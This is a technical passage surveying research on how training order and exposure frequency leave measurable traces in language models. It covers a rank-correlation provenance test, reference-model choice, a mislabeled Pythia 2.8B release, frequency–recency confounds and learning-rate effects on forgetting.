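Difference-in-differences needs checkpoints from before and after the model trained on a group of texts. A researcher who has only the final model can't measure how training on those texts changed it, but if they know the training order, they can still check whether that order left a trace. Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a test for this to establish where a model came from. A developer who suspects that someone else's chatbot is a modified copy of their model can use the test to check whether the chatbot's predictions follow the order of their own training run. Researchers who study exposure can run the same test on a model whose origin they already know.

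### How the test works

The test relies on models' tendency to predict recently seen text slightly better than text seen earlier. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026), one of the test's developers, charts a model's average loss on five groups of training texts, from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. At the step 80,000 checkpoint, loss is lowest on the group from step 75,000 and rises steadily with each earlier group. It is highest on the group from step 100,000, which the model hasn't seen yet. A model trained in a different order has nearly the same loss on all five groups.

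Biderman and colleagues' finding that training order hardly matters had discouraged at least one of the developers. Potts, too, suspects that Biderman and colleagues' strict word-for-word criterion hid the effect of order.

To run the test, the researcher draws a random sample of training sequences and looks up the step of each. They compute each sequence's log-likelihood under the model, then subtract its log-likelihood under a reference model, which is a second model that trained independently of this order. Finally, they rank the sequences once by this score and once by step, and compare the rankings with Spearman's correlation coefficient. If there are no ties, this is

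$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of sequences and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of sequence $i$. The coefficient is 1 if later sequences always have higher scores, −1 if they always have lower ones, and close to 0 if score and step are unrelated.

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the order had nothing to do with the scores. A researcher can find it by randomly reassigning the steps among the sequences $m$ times and recalculating $\rho$ each time:

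$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reassignments with } \rho \text{ at least as high}}{m+1}.$$

With 999 reassignments, the p-value can't go below 0.001, and reaching $10^{-8}$ would take 100 million. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore use a formula. They convert the correlation to

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and look this up in a t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The formula is a very good approximation for large samples, though the exact exponent of a p-value like $10^{-184}$ means little.

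### Why the p-value is valid for any texts

If a model has no connection with the training run, its scores for the sampled texts would have been the same under any other training order. The shuffle made every order equally likely, so the real order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the highest correlation among itself and 999 random reorderings. Five texts have 120 possible orders, so the scores would put them in exactly the order of training by luck 1 time in 120.

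This argument holds for any set of texts, even one that is half poems and half tax forms, because each reassignment keeps every text's score and changes only the training step paired with it. Differences in difficulty among the texts make a real trace harder to find without making false alarms more common.

If the researcher already knows that the model came from the run, a low p-value shows that the training order affected the scores. The model may still remember its training data when the p-value is high. For example, if training had raised the log-likelihood of every text by the same 5 nats, regardless of the step at which the text appeared, the correlation would be zero.

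Repeated texts can bias this test. Kuditipudi and colleagues date a sequence that occurs several times by its last occurrence. A text that occurs nine times last appears, on average, 90% of the way through a shuffled run, and such texts also tend to be easy for any model to predict. Later steps could therefore correlate with higher scores even in an unrelated model. Subtracting the reference score should remove much of this bias, and the published results show no sign of it. In more than 100 comparisons between a model and an order in which it did not train, the lowest p-value is 0.014, about what chance would produce. But the Pythia samples contain 100,000 sequences, too few to detect a correlation much below 0.01. Researchers looking for smaller effects should drop repeated texts.

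### Choosing a reference model

A good reference model tends to assign high and low likelihoods to the same texts as the model under test. Suppose log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 30 nats across sequences, but the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of only 3. The same order effect then produces a correlation ten times as large when the researcher uses the difference instead of the raw log-likelihood, and detecting it takes a hundredth as many sequences.

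Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with different reference models, using 20 million tokens. Without a reference, the p-value was 0.21. With standard Pythia models as references, it was $8.0 \times 10^{-20}$ for the model of the same size, $8.1 \times 10^{-12}$ for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.0012 for the 160-million-parameter model. With Meta's Llama 3 8B, a more capable model from a different family, it was 0.0079. In their main results, the tested model had a p-value of $7.7 \times 10^{-135}$ from fewer tokens, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the references.

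The reference model must not have been trained in the order under test. This requirement is easy to violate with Pythia, because models of every size share an order within each version of the corpus. If a researcher used the standard 1.4-billion-parameter model as a reference for the standard 6.9-billion-parameter one, both would carry a trace of the same order, and subtraction would remove part of it. If the model under test were unrelated, subtracting the reference's trace would produce a spurious negative correlation.

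Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried the average of eleven Pythia models as a reference for the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model. Five of the eleven are also labeled deduplicated, so most of those probably shared its training order. This may partly explain why the average did worse than the best single reference, with a p-value of $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$. For models of up to 410 million parameters, the PolyPythia runs with other data orders are suitable references.

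### How long the traces last

In the base models, the correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Kuditipudi and colleagues then tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo. Ai2 or other developers had fine-tuned most of these models, training them further for a particular use. The abstract reports p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, but the detailed results list seven exceptions among 41 models, four derived from Pythia and three from OLMo.

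The three OLMo exceptions still had p-values between $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. All four Pythia exceptions have 1.4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had badly damaged three of them, and their loss on pretraining text was between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the models they came from.

Traces also survive a great deal of further pretraining. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the final versions of two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models for traces of the order of their first pass through the data. After that pass, the models had trained on another 544 billion and 2.3 trillion tokens, respectively. The p-values were below $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-4}$. Detecting the second trace required testing on 256 million tokens, four times as many as the first. If the sequences were 64 tokens long, as in the other tests, p-values at those limits would correspond to correlations of about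 0.006 and 0.002.

One of the Pythia results is harder to reconcile with earlier findings. Kuditipudi and colleagues sampled 40,000 sequences from the first 70,000 steps of the deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter run and scored them with the checkpoint at step 140,000. By then the model had begun a second pass in a new order, and every sampled text had first appeared at least 70,000 steps earlier. The p-value was still $2.2 \times 10^{-66}$, which implies a correlation of about 0.09. Lesci and colleagues had found that memorization levels off after about 25,000 steps, which would suggest that texts this old are all memorized about equally well. But they had only 100 sequences per group, so they could easily have missed a slow decline.

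A model can retain a trace of one training order even after training on the same texts in several other orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a very small model, with about 3 million parameters, on 50,000 children's stories ten times, reshuffling them before each pass. The final model's scores correlated with the orders of many earlier passes, most consistently the last four or five.

A model's outputs contain much less evidence of its training order. Potts describes pilot experiments on models trained on another model's output. The developers found a signal only when they had enormous amounts of output, possibly as much as the original training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to detect the order from generated text alone, by counting the phrases it shared with each training batch. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens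 of generated text and 0.00026 with 19.2 million.

### The mislabeled 2.8B model

The test also exposed an error in one of the most widely used Pythia releases. The page for EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) says the model was trained on the deduplicated Pile. When Kuditipudi and colleagues compared the model's scores with each training order, the p-value was 0.91 for the deduplicated order and $1.2 \times 10^{-60}$ for the standard one. The older v0 release gave the expected result, with a p-value of $3.3 \times 10^{-79}$ for the deduplicated order and 0.73 for the standard one. EleutherAI therefore seems to have introduced the error when it retrained the suite.

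The model labeled as the standard 2.8B had almost the same p-value for the standard order, $5.1 \times 10^{-62}$. The corrupt files released for that model were copies or near-copies of the deduplicated model's files, so this result isn't independent confirmation.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* provides a second check on the label. The researcher briefly trained the 2.8B model from its published initial weights on the standard and deduplicated versions of the Pile, then measured how close the resulting parameters were to a published checkpoint. The standard Pile came closer in every setup where both were tested, but the margins were tiny. In the best setup, the cosine similarity was 0.999994 for the standard Pile and 0.999992 for the deduplicated one. In a control test with the deduplicated 70M model, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected. The researcher calls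 the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", though together with the rank test it leaves little doubt that the label is wrong.

Anyone who looked up exposure times for this model in the deduplicated order got the wrong steps. Their "seen" and "unseen" groups would have differed only by chance, and their study would have found no effect of exposure even if there was a large one. Running the rank test first would catch this mistake. Kuditipudi and colleagues needed about 75 minutes on one A100 GPU to score a million 64-token sequences with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100,000 sequences would take less than ten minutes.

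### Sample size and the size of the effect

For small correlations and large samples, $t$ is approximately $\rho\sqrt{n}$. A one-sided p-value of $10^{-8}$ requires $t$ to be about 5.61, so the number of sequences needed is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{5.61}{\rho}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a correlation of 0.01 therefore takes about 315,000 sequences, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 3,100. At these sample sizes, the test reaches the threshold about half the time, because the correlation in a sample varies around its true value. Reaching it four times out of five takes about a third more sequences. Longer sequences can also help. In OLMo 7B, the total number of tokens mattered more than how Kuditipudi and colleagues divided them into sequences.

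| Correlation | Sequences for $p = 10^{-8}$ | Chance that the later of two texts has the higher score | Average gap between the start and end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,100 | 53% | 0.35 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 315,000 | 50.3% | 0.035 standard deviations |
| 0.001 | 31 million | 50.03% | 0.0035 standard deviations |

The last two columns assume that scores change steadily over the run and depend only weakly on order. They show the size of the effect, which doesn't depend on how many sequences the researcher samples. With 31 million sequences, a researcher could be almost certain that a correlation of 0.001 was real, but would still be wrong almost half the time when using the scores to guess which of two texts came later.

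Comparing p-values can be very misleading about how much two models differ. For standard Pythia, Kuditipudi and colleagues report p-values of $9.6 \times 10^{-24}$ at 1.4 billion parameters and $1.3 \times 10^{-184}$ at 12 billion. Each test used 100,000 sequences, so these values correspond to correlations of about 0.03 and 0.09. The larger model shows a stronger trace, but its correlation is only about three times as high.

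Even the correlation reflects more than the effect of training order, because it also rises when a better reference removes more of the differences in difficulty between texts. A study of exposure should therefore also report the change in nats per token between early and late texts.

A correlation of 0.01 is enough to show that one model descends from another, but an effect that size may be too small to matter for privacy. Suppose that the scores of 64-token sequences have a standard deviation of 2 nats after subtracting the reference. The average gap between the first and last texts of the run would then be 0.07 nats, or about 0.1% in the probability of each token. In that case, a developer who moved a private message from the end of the run to the beginning would do almost nothing to protect it.

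### What the order reveals about a single text

Some texts could still be affected much more than average, but they are difficult to identify. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many 140-million-parameter models on different random subsets of a web corpus to estimate how often a strong membership test would correctly recognize each training text. Texts from near the end of training were easier to recognize on average. But among texts from the same step, the probability of recognition could vary by more than 15%, and for many texts it was close to one half. The probability also varied for the same text, with an average standard deviation of 0.14, so retraining with a different random seed could easily reverse the test's result.

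The model's internal activations show a similar contrast between broad patterns and single examples. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions about famous people, one after another, with made-up names replacing the real ones. A simple classifier that read the activations could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After the model was trained for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%.

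They then put every name in both of two stages and varied only which questions appeared in each. The classifier could tell which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training removed that signal completely. In their standard setup, the model went through each stage's questions five times, which is more exposure than most pretraining text gets.

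## Separating how often a text was seen from how recently

Models memorize repeated text most, which complicates the study of timing because text seen often has usually also been seen recently. A license with a thousand copies in the corpus will almost always have appeared in the last thousand steps of a Pythia run, while a text with one copy typically appeared tens of thousands of steps before the end. If the final model predicts the license better, the cause could be the number of exposures, the recency of the last one, or the wording, since licenses are easy to predict anyway.

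### Why repeated texts are also recent texts

Suppose a shuffle scatters $k$ copies of a text at random over a training run. The copies divide the run into $k+1$ gaps, counting the stretch before the first copy and the stretch after the last. By symmetry, all the gaps have the same average length, so the average time since the last exposure is $1/(k+1)$ of the run at the end of training.

| Copies | Average time since last exposure | In a 143,000-step run | Chance that the last exposure came in the final tenth |
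|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the run | 71,500 steps | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 28,600 steps | 34% |
| 9 | 10% | 14,300 steps | 61% |
| 99 | 1% | 1,430 steps | over 99.9% |

Texts with more copies tend to have been seen more recently, so a researcher who studies recency without accounting for this will mostly measure repetition. In a sample with equal numbers of one-copy and nine-copy texts, 86% of the texts last seen in the final tenth of the run have nine copies, compared with under 0.5% of those last seen in the first half. Plotting loss against the time since the last exposure could then produce an apparent forgetting curve even if the model never forgot anything, because the recent end of the plot would consist mainly of repeated texts.

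The same problem arises at earlier checkpoints. If a model has seen a text $n$ times so far, the average number of steps since the last exposure is $1/(n+1)$ of the steps elapsed.

### What the shuffle randomizes

The shuffle doesn't randomize how many copies a text has, and texts with many copies differ from texts with few. It also doesn't randomize how often a name appears, and the things named often differ from those named rarely. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, report 441 million mentions of China in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Larger countries tend to have more mentions (the correlation between log area and log mentions is 0.62), so a model can often name the larger of two countries by picking the one it has seen more.

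Repeated and rare texts may also respond differently to another exposure. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts memorized sequences into categories, partly by how many copies they have, and predicts memorization better with these categories than without them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* also used its simulated updates to the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to measure how closely an update on a sequence pointed in the direction that lowers the loss on that sequence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, memorized sequences scored 0.3 to 0.4 if they had more than five copies and about 0.25 if they had fewer. Sequences the model hadn't memorized scored about 0.18.

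Among texts with the same total, however, chance alone decides when each copy appears, and so how many copies the model has seen by a given checkpoint. When a fraction $f$ of the run is over, the number seen has a binomial distribution with

$$\text{mean} = kf, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{kf(1-f)}.$$

For texts with ten copies, the model will have seen an average of 5 copies by the halfway point, with a standard deviation of 1.6. It will have seen about 17% of these texts at most three times and another 17% at least seven times. The two groups should be alike in source, wording and difficulty, so a difference in their average loss is an effect of the exposures.

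The total has to include copies that appear after the checkpoint, because a text with seven exposures by the halfway point usually has more copies still to come than a text with three. Without the full count, the researcher would again be comparing licenses with rarer texts. Several copies in one packed sequence share a step and count as one exposure.

The standard Pythia models suit this analysis better than the deduplicated ones, which have fewer repeated texts and begin a second pass over their data. Because the standard run stops before the end of its corpus, the researcher should count only the copies that appeared in its 143,000 training steps.

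### Comparing texts with equal totals

Holding the total number of exposures fixed doesn't separate frequency from recency. Halfway through a 143,000-step run, texts with three exposures so far last appeared 17,900 steps earlier on average, and texts with seven last appeared 8,900 steps earlier. Isolating frequency also requires holding the step of the last exposure fixed.

Suppose a corpus contains ten copies each of 100,000 texts. At the halfway point of training, the researcher keeps the texts that the model last saw 5,000 to 6,000 steps earlier, about 4,900 in all. The number of exposures up to that point still varies among them, with a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The model will have seen about 420 of them exactly three times and 710 exactly seven times. Texts in these two groups have the same number of copies in the corpus and almost the same last exposure, so the difference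 between the groups' average log-likelihoods estimates the effect of four more exposures earlier in the run. A regression on the number of exposures would use all 4,900 texts.

Recency is easiest to estimate for texts with a single copy. With repeated texts, changing the time of the last exposure changes the others too. If the last of five exposures came a fifth of the way through the run, the other four must have come even earlier. The researcher can deal with this by giving every exposure its own effect, which depends on its age. For texts with a total of $k$ copies, let $N_b(x)$ be the number of exposures in age band $b$, such as 1,000 to 5,000 steps before the checkpoint. The regression is then

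$$Y_c(x) = \alpha_k + \sum_b \beta_b N_b(x) + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the average score that texts with this total would have if all their copies were still to come, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the remaining variation between texts. The coefficient $\beta_b$ is the effect of moving one copy from the future into band $b$. Plotting these coefficients against age gives a forgetting curve. If the model never forgot anything, they would all be equal, and only the number of exposures would matter.

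This regression assumes that the effects of separate exposures add up. The tenth exposure may well have less effect than the first, so the researcher should fit low and high exposure totals separately and check whether the curves have the same shape.

There may be too few texts with exactly the same total. Pooling texts with between 8 and 12 copies would bring back some of the original problem, because the model will tend to have seen the texts with 12 copies more often. Replacing the number of exposures with the surplus, $n - kf$, the number seen minus the number expected, solves this. A text with ten copies and seven exposures at the halfway point has a surplus of 2, and so does a text with twenty copies and twelve exposures. The average surplus is zero for every total, so common texts don't tend to have a larger surplus.

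The comparison works best for texts with few total copies, because the number of copies seen by the halfway point of training varies more relative to its mean. The standard deviation is 32% of the mean for texts with ten copies and 1% for texts with ten thousand.

### What studies of frequency have measured

The main frequency studies on Pythia and OLMo compare different facts, so their results mix the effect of frequency with the effects of other differences between common and rare facts.

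Biderman and colleagues tested arithmetic as well as trivia. They asked deduplicated Pythia checkpoints for sums and products and averaged the accuracy over all questions with the same first number. They then compared that average with how often the number had appeared in the text each checkpoint had seen. As with trivia, the correlation appeared only in the larger models, after about step 65,000. For multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of the numbers and the least common tenth widened over training.

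Recounting at every checkpoint makes little difference for common terms. By step 65,000, the model has seen about two thirds of the first-pass mentions of every common number, so the numbers rank in almost the same order as at any other checkpoint. The new correlation therefore reflects a change in the model rather than in the relative counts. The smaller models answered few questions correctly even late in training, so there was little variation in accuracy for frequency to explain. Among trivia facts with about ten mentions, it would be possible to compare those with equal totals. The probability of the correct answer would be a better measure than accuracy for these facts, since the models would get few of the questions right.

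In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its object, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of frequency correlated only weakly with the probability of recall at steps 5,000 and 10,000, but the correlation reached 0.95 by step 30,000 and was 0.93 at step 400,000.

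Frequency was a less reliable guide to individual facts. Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency cutoff in each language that best separated the facts the model could recall from those it couldn't. The best cutoffs correctly classified between 60% of facts in Spanish and 84% in Greek. In English, the cutoff was 108 documents, and nearly all the errors were facts above it that the model failed to recall.

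They also counted documents in the whole corpus, so a fact has the same frequency at every checkpoint. This hides useful variation early in training. By step 5,000, the model had seen only 1.25% as much text as it would by step 400,000. A fact mentioned 80 times over the 400,000 steps would have appeared once on average by step 5,000, with a 37% chance of not having appeared at all. A researcher who found the step at which each mention appeared could compare facts with the same total number of mentions, some already seen by step 5,000 and others not.

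In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and linked every mention of a person, place or other entity to the training step at which it appeared. They then tested the largest model every 20,000 steps and grouped facts by how many passages in that interval mentioned both the subject and the answer. The model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 mentions, and forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 mentions, even though it had just trained on them again. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone doesn't explain learning and forgetting. Part of the forgetting may occur simply because the model already gets more of the common facts right, so there are more for it to forget.

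Their records would allow a comparison of passages seen equally often but at different times. However, the training software groups passages by length, so a researcher would first have to check that long and short passages are spread evenly over each pass through the data. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) also keeps a running count of how often each fact has appeared, and tests a model after each of 42 slices of a shuffled corpus.

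*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines models that continue training on updated facts. How often an entity appeared in the original training data best predicted whether the models learned a new fact about it. They repeatedly learned and lost facts about common entities, but barely learned facts about rare ones. This suggests that the effect of a new exposure depends on how familiar the subject already is. That is another reason to analyze small and large totals separately.

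Researchers have to change the data to isolate the effect of total frequency. Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen more often, regardless of which was larger. When the researchers selected text so that every country was mentioned about equally often, this tendency became much weaker, and the models learned the correct answers sooner. This selection may also have changed other features of the training data, but the experiment is much stronger evidence about total frequency than a correlation across countries.

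The apparent effect of frequency also depends on how memorization is measured. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) trained Mistral 7B on artificial text that included three strings at different frequencies. When memorization was measured with one fixed threshold for all strings, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes, and the others after 10 and 12. When it was measured as counterfactual memorization, the order reversed.

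### Forgetting curves for injected facts

Researchers who insert new text into training can choose how often it appears and how far apart the exposures are. Hubble's developers inserted passages at chosen phases of training. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* used 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Starting from saved OLMo checkpoints, the researchers inserted 40 passages once, 40 ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and the remaining 40 ten times with different wording each time. They then trained on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

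After each update, they measured the log-probability $\ell$ of a key phrase at the end of a test sentence. They defined retention as the share of the peak gain that remained $t$ steps after the peak following the last exposure:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}.$$

Measuring $t$ from the last exposure allows passages seen once and passages seen ten times to be compared after the same number of steps. Retention fell almost linearly with the logarithm of $t$. For exact duplicates in the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, it fell by 0.25 for each tenfold increase in $t$. The model therefore lost about a quarter of the peak gain between 10 and 100 steps, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000.

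If the line continued, retention would reach zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The paper suggests that a model can never build up knowledge of a fact whose mentions are further apart than a threshold like this, because it loses each gain before the next mention. In a run of 400,000 steps, a fact would need about 16 evenly spaced mentions to keep the gaps within 25,000 steps. If shuffling placed those 16 mentions at random, more than a third of the gaps would be longer than the threshold, but many others would be far shorter, so the model could still build up knowledge of the fact during a cluster of mentions.

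The zero point is also extrapolated far beyond the 1,500 steps of data, and the paper cautions that the real threshold may differ. In Pythia, Lesci and colleagues found that average memorization leveled off after about 25,000 steps, and Kuditipudi and colleagues detected traces of training order after 70,000.

An older experiment also found that forgetting levels off. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues inserted a validation set once during training and tracked the share of its tokens that the model predicted correctly. The share fell quickly and then approached a floor, which was higher in larger models. Part of this floor isn't memory, because models also predict many tokens correctly in text they have never seen, and larger models predict more of them. The researchers also compared different repetition schedules for the same text, which avoids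 this problem. In a 125-million-parameter model, inserting the set more times raised the floor by around 0.01, while spreading the repetitions out changed it by only about 0.001, regardless of the interval.

For the invented facts, exact duplicates produced larger gains than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences, but those gains faded faster. By 2,000 steps after the first insertion, the two groups had reached similar levels. In the 7-billion-parameter model, retention of the original sentences fell by 0.25 per tenfold increase in time for duplicates and 0.21 for paraphrases. In the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage, it fell slightly faster for paraphrases (0.26) than for duplicates (0.24). The two groups also used different passages, so the advantage of paraphrases is uncertain.

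The first exposure had the largest effect, and the effects of later ones were roughly constant. A regression that adds up the effects of individual exposures is therefore a reasonable approximation for up to ten exposures, if it treats the first one separately.

The researchers also reduced the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128. The projected zero point for duplicates dropped from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, and they concluded that larger batches make models more resistant to forgetting. Much of this 37-fold difference comes from measuring time in tokens, because the model makes 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text with the smaller batches. Measured in updates, the zero points are about 25,000 and 10,800, a 2.3-fold difference. The small-batch run also reset the optimizer, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Researchers who compare forgetting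 across runs with different batch sizes should therefore report time in both updates and tokens.

### First exposure and latest exposure

When a text appears several times in training, the age of its first exposure might matter as well as the age of its latest. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked at this in the Llama model they fine-tuned on six sets of questions, one after another. The model's average activations for the names in each set lined up in the order of training. When they trained the model again on one of the earlier sets, as a seventh stage, that set's average moved to the most recent end of the line, so its position depended mainly on the latest exposure.

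Two further results show that position along the line depends on more than recency. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of 5 moved that set further toward the recent end, as if the model had seen it more recently. The averages also kept their original order after the 30 mixed passes, when all the names were equally recent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the average time of all exposures may be a better explanation, but they doubt this too, because the signal stopped shrinking after the first few mixed passes.

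These experiments used fine-tuning in separate stages, whereas pretraining mixes old and new subjects in every batch. They also measured activations, which might differ between old and recent names without affecting how well the model predicts text about them.

A researcher can take texts that appear exactly twice in the pretraining data, select those last seen, for example, 10,000 to 11,000 steps before the final checkpoint, and compare the ones first seen early in training with the ones first seen later. The shuffle placed both copies at random, so a difference in average log-likelihood between the two groups would show that the age of the first exposure still matters after the second.

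### Paraphrases and other uncounted exposures

Searching for exact copies misses many exposures. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted sequences of about 100 tokens into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. A membership test had an AUC of 0.90 with ten exact copies, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. With ten versions that each had four tokens changed, the AUC was 0.87, so the model learned almost as much from near-copies as from exact ones. With 32 tokens changed, the AUC was 0.68.

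Shilov and colleagues also searched the Pile and found that almost 30% of its repeated sequences have a near-copy with at most four changed tokens, and 10% have as many near-copies as exact ones. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) groups sequences by their number of exact copies and acknowledges that it probably underestimates memorization by leaving out near-copies.

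Facts are harder to count than texts because a document can state a fact without using the expected names. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call them "the team", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds sentences about the city. Gottesman and colleagues tried adding known aliases to the search, but precision fell as low as 27%, compared with over 97% for their own annotations. The missing mentions may also be in another language. Liu and colleagues chose a frequency cutoff to predict which facts a model would recall. In Arabic, nearly all the wrong predictions were for facts that the model recalled despite a low count. They attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are often common.

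Comparisons between texts with different totals are most vulnerable to this problem. A text with many exact copies probably has many near-copies too, and the researcher will attribute the effect of both to the exact copies. Comparisons between texts with equal totals are safer because the shuffle places the uncounted copies independently of the counted ones. Among these texts, those with three recorded exposures and those with seven will have, on average, the same number of unrecorded exposures, so the unrecorded exposures can't create a difference between the groups by themselves.

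If a text has uncounted near-copies, the model may have seen similar text after the recorded date. Suppose a text's only exact copy appeared 60% of the way through the run. A single near-copy would have a 40% chance of appearing later, and with four near-copies, the chance that at least one appeared later is 87%. The forgetting curve then describes the effect of one exact copy on a model that has often seen similar text more recently, and this effect is probably smaller than it would be for a text with no near-copies.

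Like the OLMo texts that were extractable by step 5,000, some rare sequences in Pythia became easier to predict too early for their recorded exposures to explain it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* found that, among rare sequences, those Pythia eventually memorized already had lower loss by step 1,000 than those it never memorized. Each memorized sequence had at most five recorded copies, so if the shuffle spread the copies evenly over the run, Pythia would have trained on no more than about 3% of these sequences by that step.

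## Separating recency from the learning-rate schedule

Researchers can't study recency by itself even with a text that has one copy and no near-copies. The text's position in the training order determines how many steps have passed since the model trained on it, the learning rate at that step, and the learning rates of all later updates. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) lists Pythia among the many models whose learning rate warms up briefly and then falls along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. In such a run, the model trains on an early text at nearly the peak rate, and most of the large updates come afterward. By the last thousand steps, the rate is about a tenth of the peak, and only a few small updates follow any text seen then.

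Because the shuffle randomizes position, comparing early and late texts gives a sound estimate of the total effect of position under the run's learning-rate schedule. That estimate is enough for a developer deciding where to put a sensitive document in the same run. But it doesn't show how fast models forget in general, and the same positions could rank differently under another schedule.

Recency effects are never entirely separate from the learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate were zero for the last 10,000 steps, every text would get 10,000 steps older while the model stayed the same. Researchers can instead hope to separate the effect of the learning rate at exposure from the effect of later updates.

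### Exposure step, checkpoint and age

Following each group of texts across many checkpoints gives a grid of effects, like Lesci and colleagues' memorization profiles. This grid doesn't separate recency from the learning-rate schedule, because it has only two dimensions. A text's age at a checkpoint, meaning the number of steps since exposure, is always the checkpoint's step minus the exposure step. Demographers have the same problem with age, calendar year and year of birth, which they call the age-period-cohort problem.

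Let $g$ be the exposure step, $c$ the checkpoint and $a = c - g$ the age. If the effect of exposure changes at a steady rate with each of them, it is

$$\alpha g + \beta c + \gamma a = (\alpha - \gamma)\,g + (\beta + \gamma)\,c.$$

The grid determines the two sums in brackets, but infinitely many combinations of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ produce the same sums, and adding texts or checkpoints wouldn't change that. For example, suppose the effect falls by 1 nat for every 10,000 steps of age and depends on nothing else. The grid would look identical if age didn't matter, but the effect rose by 1 nat for every 10,000 steps later that the model saw a group, and fell by 1 nat for all groups with every 10,000 steps of training.

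*LLM360* (2023), which introduced the Amber model, tested ten Amber checkpoints on text from different parts of the run. Each checkpoint had memorized its latest text much more than older text. But the memorization score on any one stretch of text dropped only a little after the model moved on to later text, then kept rising, probably because the model was getting better at predicting all text. Difference-in-differences removes that general improvement from the raw scores, but not changes over the run in how strongly the model learns new text or how well it retains it.

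Knowing the schedule helps, because a researcher can replace the bare step count with a measure of how much updating has happened since exposure. One such measure is the cumulative later learning rate,

$$S(g,c) = \sum_{s=g+1}^{c} \frac{\eta_s}{\eta_{\max}},$$

where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at step $s$ and $\eta_{\max}$ is its peak. The unit is one step at the peak rate. In Pythia, a text from step 10,000 is 25,000 steps old at the step 35,000 checkpoint, and a text from step 70,000 is equally old at step 95,000. Under the cosine schedule, about 24,000 peak-rate steps of updating have followed the first text and only about 11,000 have followed the second.

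This breaks the exact link between the three quantities only if the researcher assumes that forgetting depends on the learning rate in a particular way, so a theory of how the schedule affects forgetting is useful.

### How the optimizer weights early and late updates

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, study the last column of the grid. They compute the finished model's loss on every training batch and plot it against when the model trained on that batch. They call this plot a training re-evaluation curve. The order is random, so the batches are equally difficult on average, and a dip in the curve marks batches that the model retained better.

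Their explanation of the curve starts from AdamW, the optimizer that most developers of large language models use. At each step, AdamW shrinks every parameter slightly, which is called weight decay, and then adds the new update:

$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} + \eta_t u_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters, $\lambda$ for the weight decay setting and $u_t$ for a direction computed from recent gradients. This is a moving average: each new value keeps most of the old one and mixes in a little of the latest input. If we unroll it over a run of $T$ steps, the final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates, and the update from step $i$ has the coefficient

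$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j\lambda).$$

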